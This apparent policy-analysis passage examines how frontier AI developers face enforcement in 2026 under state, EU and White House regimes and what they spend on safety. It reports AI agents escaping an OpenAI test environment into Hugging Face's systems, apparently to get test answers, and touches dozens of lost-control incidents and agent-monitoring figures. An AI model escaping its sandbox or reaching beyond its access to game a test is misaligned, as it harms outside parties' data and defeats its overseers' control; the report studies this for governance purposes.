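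The Board may also inspect fewer audits. In slides that PCAOB staff prepared for discussion in 2026, which are not Board policy, inspectors would choose 10 to 25 audits at a large lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a large higher-risk one, plus some targeted audits. At a lower-risk firm with 1,000 audits, the chance of an ordinary selection would fall from about 1 in 20 to between 1 in 40 and 1 in 100. The Board still punishes auditors, and it created five specialist enforcement units in November 2026, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

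Audit firms' lawyers have already noticed the change. *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, a July 2026 memo from the law firm King & Spalding, describes a "uniquely favorable climate" for contesting what inspectors find and encourages firms to consider it. Lawyers who want the work may exaggerate, but audit partners who believe them have less reason to spend extra hours on an audit.

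## The enforcement that AI developers face in 2026

American audit firms have had the same inspector for more than twenty years, and their lawyers can tell when it is becoming less strict. AI developers have almost no such experience. California's law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules only in August. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. Managers must therefore base their beliefs about enforcement mostly on the wording of the rules and on a lawsuit that California brought under older laws.

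These regulators do have very few firms to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, while OSHA and its state partners have about one inspector for every 7,000 workplaces. Even a small agency could examine every major developer each year. The agency is much less certain to find a problem the developer hadn't reported, or to punish one it found.

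### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have extra duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI testing organisation METR, sets out the requirements. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside experts and protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The penalty for breaking the framework, failing to report a serious incident or misleading the public about catastrophic risk is up to $1 million per violation.

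The developer therefore writes many of the rules that the state will hold it to. If it promises to run a particular test before every release, missing that test is a violation, but almost nothing would violate a promise of "appropriate testing". Fining companies for broken promises gives them some reason to promise less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

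SB 53 created no routine inspections. The state relies on what companies publish and what they send to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

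Self-reporting has a poor record. Norwegian importers that audited themselves reported violations far less often than inspectors found them at the importers they visited. California's main safeguard is whistleblower protection. Staff who assess or manage risk can take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, and the law forbids their employer to retaliate. Any employee in California can report a breach of the law itself. An engineer who has watched a company skip its own tests may know more than an inspector could learn in a week, but the state can't count on the engineer to report it.

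It is unclear how many people California has assigned to this work, but the state and the AI companies are recruiting from the same small group. Among the Carnegie report's contributors, one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has gone to OpenAI. This overlap needn't make California lenient, since the American states whose bank examiners often left for jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter than the rest.

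### The first test of the Californian law

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had left one of its test environments and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had apparently been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

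SB 53 did not cover the event, which state officials said fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's critical incidents are deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls. The last comes closest to the event, but it also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. California sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the event, which involved five datasets, was far below that. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

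A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it was the first major developer to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

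The request may have been both sincere and convenient. OpenAI had disclosed the July incident without a legal duty to do so, so having to report the next one would add little burden. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents within days, and the new rule would bind them too. The narrow definition would exclude a model that escaped its test environment without affecting anyone else, although that is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

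California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on the 30th (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, filing a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Its caption cites the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and, by the company's own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

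If so, the new reporting rules would have helped less than they seem to. SB 53's deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they give companies no incentive to look for incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. A company spokesperson listed its responses, including published technical reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the suit.

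The penalty OpenAI faces depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. If it instead counted each misled user, a million users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI hand over any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. Those changes could affect the company more than the fine.

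The case shows other developers that California is willing to act quickly. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, while EPA and the states often took more than 270 days to deal with high priority violators whose breaches they already knew about. But developers can learn little from the case about the chance of being caught, because OpenAI had announced the incident itself.

The case could also lead developers to disclose less. The complaint contrasts the 80-odd incidents with the 27, about a third, that OpenAI had disclosed publicly, though no law is known to have required it to publish the rest. If Bonta wins because OpenAI's public statements didn't match what it knew, other companies will have a reason to be more candid, but if he wins mainly because the incident happened, a manager may conclude that announcing it was the mistake. The outcome could increase or reduce the information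 that SB 53 depends on.

A day before California announced its subpoena, reports emerged that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. The state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services, which examines the state's banks, will oversee developers. It has long experience of judging firms that know more about their own risks than it does,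 but it is unclear how many staff it will assign to AI.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own. This may matter less than it seems, because the main developers employ many people in California, where the law protects whistleblowers.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require this of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Legislators in both other states had considered mandatory outside checks. New York's requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the bill. California's was added to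 SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, which instead requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. A developer will probably prepare one set of documents for all three states, so it will likely follow the strictest version of each rule. Having three enforcers also makes it more likely that at least one will act. If each state independently had a 10% chance of catching a given failure, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 27%. In practice their chances are surely linked, because all three will read much the same reports.

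### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach and the heaviest fines. Its safety rules cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and offer it in Europe, unless regulators grant a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules.

The EU AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market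 access*).

The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is small for a continent but not for the number of companies. With five frontier laboratories, the unit has about seven people for each, whereas one supervisor for every three American thrifts was normal in the late 1980s. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the unit could finish 24 a year. Its size might be less of a problem than keeping up with each new model and hiring people who understand these models as well as the companies' own staff do.

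The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected a provider to have checked whether its model counted as general-purpose or posed a systemic risk, drafted the required documentation and appointed a representative. The Office also expected the provider to have signed the EU's Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of the riskiest models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

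Asking for paperwork is a light form of inspection, much like reading the unsupervised thrifts' accounts from Washington. The AI Office also has the power to test the model itself. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler recalls that supervision was very cooperative before August, so the requests are a change of tone. No fine is known to have followed.

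The Code of Practice is more demanding than the American state laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and to have qualified outside evaluators test new models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They should give evaluators adequate access, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days. An event like the one in July would probably count as a serious breach, if the rules cover models that a company is still testing.

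Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show by other means that it complies. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies in this position may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This is a little like Harrington's two lists, except that a company moves to the stricter list by refusing the Code, before anyone has found it breaking the rules.

### The White House accord

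No federal law sets safety rules for frontier developers. The White House has relied on their cooperation instead, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A June executive order created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had agreements with five companies to evaluate models before release. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that nobody could hold the government to account for a process they couldn't see (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

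On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls and risk reviews, outside audits, and boards that would review the auditors' reports. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

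The accord originally had no dates. A task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed a timetable with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

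The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The existing deadlines also do not require a company to show the report to the government. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any model.

The accord carries no penalty, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. It could still acquire some legal force by accident, because companies that break public promises can face claims for deceiving the public. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on that idea. A developer's lawyers might therefore take the accord more seriously than its wording suggests, or advise the company to say as little as possible about how it is implementing the accord.

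The federal government can also act harshly without a safety law. On 12 June it used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, as CSIS recounts. Managers might reasonably see the government as unlikely to intervene but capable of doing great damage when it does. However, they can learn little from an export order about which safety precautions would prevent the next one, so it gives them only a weak reason to invest in any particular precaution.

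### Who would audit the developers

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did when many of their auditors reported false results. AI auditors could depend even more on each client. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients loses 0.1% of them if one leaves, while an auditor that worked for every frontier developer would lose 20% if there were only five.

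The remedies that worked in Gujarat were to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck some of their work. Random assignment would be easy to run with so few AI developers, but it might not achieve much because there are also few auditors, and they would all hope for the same future clients. Rechecking seems more promising. Accountants worked longer hours after PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency in their audits, and AI auditors have no equivalent inspector.

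A government could avoid the problem by doing the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this option in its comments on a frontier developer's policy blueprint, which assumes that a private industry of assessors will develop where none exists now. The institute argues that, for about five laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. The EU's 36 evaluators are the closest test of that claim. However, a government team has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and an election can change its priorities suddenly.

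Audits also need consequences. In Gujarat they probably cut pollution because the regulator could close a plant. The institute thinks legal liability for severe harm would provide those consequences in AI, with no blanket exemption for developers that pass their assessments. But the blueprint includes liability only as a principle and leaves the standard to governments. Until a government sets one, an auditor's bad report would have to influence a developer through embarrassment, its board or a state's Attorney General.

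### Whether the state laws will last

The Trump administration wants to replace the state laws with one light federal framework, an approach known as pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws. Despite this campaign, Illinois passed SB 315 and California sued OpenAI.

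A challenge to a law in court or Congress can weaken the law even if the challenge fails, because managers discount a penalty that the state may never collect. The firm in the simple model of a safety budget, with private losses of $8 million and an 8% chance of being caught and fined $100 million, spends $3 million on safety. If its managers think there is a 50% chance that a court or Congress will remove the law before the state can collect, the expected fine halves and spending falls to about $2.5 million. The effect should be larger for precautions that pay off over years, like the scrubber that was worth building only if scrutiny lasted at least 50 weeks. Pre-emption would also remove all three state laws at once, and with them any advantage of having several enforcers.

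A federal law might instead be stronger than the state laws it replaced. CSIS finds that states and foreign governments have converged on safety frameworks, risk assessments, mitigation and disclosure, and suggests that a federal law could borrow from them. For now, developers don't know which outcome to expect. A federal law is less likely to displace the suit against OpenAI than SB 53, because the suit rests on general laws that apply to every kind of business.

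| Regime | Chance of inspection | Maximum penalty | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No routine inspections; chance of an investigation unknown | $1 million per violation | Untested, though the state has sued OpenAI under other laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unknown; begins January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation | Unknown |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | No penalty for a missing audit can arise before 2028 | Unknown; federal pre-emption could come first |
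| EU AI Act | High for a request for documents; unknown for a test of the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | First requests sent within weeks; willingness to fine unknown |
| White House accord | An audit by a firm the company hires, with no date for finishing | None | Low; rests on reputation and the White House's continued interest |

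## What AI developers spend on safety and whether enforcement has moved it

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, so it is hard to tell whether the new laws have changed that spending. No known law requires them to report it in a common form, and there is no agreed definition of what counts. It could include computing power for safety experiments or for monitoring the developer's own systems, safety researchers' pay, fees for outside testing, and sales lost by holding a model back. No regulator is known to collect data from AI developers comparable to the staff hours that the largest American audit firms report.

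### Six per cent of research compute

The best available figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, lists compute allocation among three things the company measures and thinks the public should see.

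The company warned against reading safety's 6% share of compute as its total safety effort. Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If one researcher in five worked on safety and used a quarter as much compute as each of the others, safety would account for only about 6% of compute.

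The estimate also covers only one week. Anthropic made it and decided what to count as safety work, though the company says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor the figures. The total excludes compute that serves customers, so it may omit filters that block dangerous requests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Leading AI companies* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research and development took between a third and two thirds of that, and the July week was typical, safety work used roughly $200 million to $400 million of compute in the quarter.

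Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending on safety compute can therefore rise even as its share of the total falls. If that share halved to 3% at Anthropic over the next year, the company's spending on safety compute would still double.

### Figures from other developers

No other frontier developer is known to have published a comparable share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, including an unknown amount of safety work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research and development compute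 over roughly a year each. Both companies had to disclose these totals to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but neither total shows safety spending separately.

In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest training and testing more closely, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the overhead varies a lot between tasks (刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

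That 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6% because it is relative to the compute used by the monitored work. If that work made up 30% of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring would come to 6% of the original total. If it made up 5%, monitoring would come to 1%.

In July 2023 OpenAI had made a much larger 20% pledge. Over four years, it would give that share of the compute it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said it had at times struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the company never delivered the 20%.

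The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the total by 2025. No regulator could have enforced the promise, but under California's current law, a large developer that wrote such a promise into its safety framework and broke it could face a penalty.

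OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has promised larger sums. It committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it said it would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The resilience money is meant to support independent testing, industry standards and safety research. It is unclear how the Foundation will divide the total between health and resilience, and grants to outsiders don't show how much care the company takes with its own models.

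| Developer | Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% | Its research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | About 20% extra | The compute used by the work it monitors | From August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 20%, promised | The compute it had secured by July 2023 | Four years; not delivered, according to *Fortune* |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion, promised | Health and AI resilience together | The year from March 2026 |

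Human review is another precaution, and Anthropic has published some figures on it. In August 2026, its software blocked about one in 47,000 actions by AI agents on its own systems, IT之家 reports. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Whether 50 is too few depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts, which the figures don't show.

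### Counting publications

Research papers are easier to count than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, all published by the end of 2025. It used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then rounded each estimate to yes or no. It then used a regression to trace how each company's share of safety research had changed.

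Safety's share of posts rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's fall may reflect changes in its blog more than changes in its research, because it had many more products to write about in 2025 than in 2021. A company that published ten safety posts and ten others one year, then 12 and 28 the next, would have published more safety work even though safety's share fell from 50% to 30%.

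The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and Google DeepMind's list of papers can't be compared fairly with blogs that carry only selected work. Titles can mislead a classifier. The count's greatest limit for studying enforcement is that it stops just before California's law took effect, though it could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it with the same method.

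### What changed as the laws took effect

Developers' behaviour did change around the start of California's law in January 2026 and of the EU's enforcement powers in August.

| When | Enforcement | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | None specific to frontier AI in the US | xAI published a safety framework and released a model that exceeded its limit a week later |
| Shortly before January 2026 | California's law about to take effect | Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with it |
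| February 2026 | California's law in force | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause; critics accused OpenAI and Google of bypassing their own frameworks |
| By June 2026 | EU powers two months away | All five large American developers had published or updated fuller frameworks |
| August 2026 | EU powers in force from the 2nd | OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring |

The clearest change was in the safety frameworks that developers publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. By June 2026 it had found no full framework from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. The difference looks like an effect of the law, since the Californian rules probably don't reach the three Chinese companies,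 but the big American developers had already promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, before California's law existed. The Institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Its grades, awarded by a panel of seven experts, roughly show how practice changed between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, though they also cover matters that have little to do with spending, such as the military use of AI. Among the five American developers, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one was unchanged. Eight companies are far too few to compare statistically, but nothing here suggests that the developers facing the new law improved more than the others.

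Since 2023, Anthropic had followed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stronger safeguards, or a pause, if its models became dangerous enough. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that Anthropic did not submit this policy to comply with the Californian law. It instead wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. The state can therefore enforce only the vaguer of the two documents. Gallagher is not a neutral observer, since he writes for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' breaches of their own policies. A company might reasonably keep its more ambitious plans out of a legal document, but a firm that feared fines for broken promises would act the same way.

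In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations concern competition and the company's own rules, not the new law. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

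Other disputes arose that month, when the Californian law was already in force. OpenAI classed a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at cyberattacks. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework should then have required safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it could not reliably measure. Google released a new version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the model it was supposedly built on. Google at first pointed to safety tests of the older model, and later said it had done more tests but did not publish them at the time.

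xAI's breach came before the law took effect. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding. Developers were thus stretching their own rules both before and after January 2026, and three or four cases can't show whether the law made this rarer. California is not known to have penalised any developer under it. With the maximum at $1 million per violation, a manager could be forgiven for not worrying much. At the $65 billion a year that Anthropic's revenue had reached by the end of July, according to 刘, $1 million is about eight minutes' income.

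### OpenAI's pause

The largest known change in spending came in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the company as moving resources towards safety. Delay is a real disadvantage to a developer in a race, even if it doesn't appear in any safety budget.

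OpenAI announced this 16 days after the AI Office's powers began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute it to the EU. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* instead cites the July intrusion at Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. Constantin dates that evidence to 7 August. OpenAI would probably have acted on these events without a new regulator, though managers who expected questions from one may have acted faster.

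Some outsiders doubted that safety was the reason for the pause. 刘 reports suspicions online that a safety pause could become a respectable way to explain a training run that had gone badly. Nobody outside the company could tell whether that had happened. OpenAI's investors were unhappy that its revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That pressure gave it good reason not to stop training just for appearances, which makes the sceptics' story less likely, but it might well have welcomed the saving in compute.

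### Why the dates can't settle it

Unlike California's lottery for workplace inspections, the AI laws apply to all the leading developers at once, which leaves no similar firms for comparison. If all five large American developers raised their safety spending in 2026, that would be closer to one observation than five. The chance of five increases would be only 1 in 32 if each developer were independently as likely to cut spending as to raise it, but their choices aren't independent. They compete for the same staff and read about the same accidents, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions like OpenAI's within days. One summer of alarming incidents could raise spending at all five.

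Developers also knew the dates well in advance. American banks began to change their accounts up to six months before a strict examiner arrived, and an AI developer preparing for August 2026 would also have started early. Some of a law's effect may therefore appear before it comes into force, and some may come long afterwards, once a regulator has fined somebody and managers take the threat seriously.

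Competition and the stock market also affect how careful AI developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that they are under pressure to justify these valuations with ever better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. These pressures give developers a reason to hurry. A stock listing can also make a company more careful, since a disaster just before the sale would be very expensive for its owners. Someone who simply compares dates could mistake either effect for the effect of a regulator.

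Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They may be trying to prevent stricter regulation, which would be a response to the threat of enforcement. Or they may simply want a rule that binds their competitors, as Kaplan's remark suggests.

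### Disclosing compute by purpose

The question would be easier to answer if every developer regularly reported figures in a common form. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow frontier development, and sees disclosure as the first step. Anthropic has a similar use in mind. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

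*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for reporting how AI companies use their compute. A company would log every job its chips run, with the owner, model and data, and sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks, it could publish a breakdown along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as not advancing capabilities. An auditor would check the result. The paper's example breakdown gives 64% of compute to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to filters that catch misuse, with most of the rest used to serve customers.

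In that example, other research is 4 parts in 68 of all research compute, or about 6%, the same as Anthropic's figure. If misuse filters also count as safety, safety's share is 8% of all compute. A developer that can choose its own definition could report either number, so a common reporting form would matter as much as an honest auditor.

Much AI research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities, because they want a definition that companies can't exploit to keep speeding up. This rule is sensible for limiting the pace of AI, but it would understate safety spending. A researcher studying enforcement could accept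 this if the definition stayed the same from year to year.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That error hardly matters for their main purpose, checking that capabilities research has fallen from about two thirds of compute to a fifth. But if the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the entire safety share in their example. An audited disclosure could then reliably show that a developer had cut capabilities research but fail to show that it had doubled safety research.

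Dean and Larsen want developers to publish these figures where a false statement carries a penalty, first in the framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures. Securities law has already led to one admission from Anthropic. Its current scaling policy has a threshold for AI making AI progress at least twice as fast as before, and the company said in a filing for its stock listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for safety compute, which Gan (2026) analyses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Nobody could enforce those minimums without the same kind of reporting.

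Staffing data may arrive sooner. Epoch AI archives job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, so a researcher could count safety posts before and after each legal date. Advertisements show only an intention to hire, and two companies are a small sample, but the archive doesn't depend on what the companies choose to disclose about themselves.

Even perfect spending figures would not show whether enforcement had changed spending without something to compare them with. Aobdia could learn a great deal from only eight audit firms because inspectors reviewed only some of each firm's audits. An AI regulator could do something similar by choosing at random which of a developer's models or written promises to examine closely, then comparing the compute and staff time devoted to them with those devoted to the rest. This would measure the effect of a check on the work checked, but it would miss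 any company-wide change, which could be the larger part of the effect if a developer sets one safety budget for everything.

### Fines for poor data security

Spending on computer security is the closest digital parallel to spending on AI safety. Poor security can harm a company's customers more than the company itself, and outsiders rarely see the budget. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security by up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

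Early cases showed managers that a final penalty can differ greatly from the threatened one. In July 2019 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach. In October 2020 it fined the airline £20 million, after considering the airline's arguments and, to a small extent, the pandemic. A manager who had based a security budget on the announcement would have overestimated the penalty ninefold. The same could happen with the EU's AI fines, whose typical size nobody yet knows.

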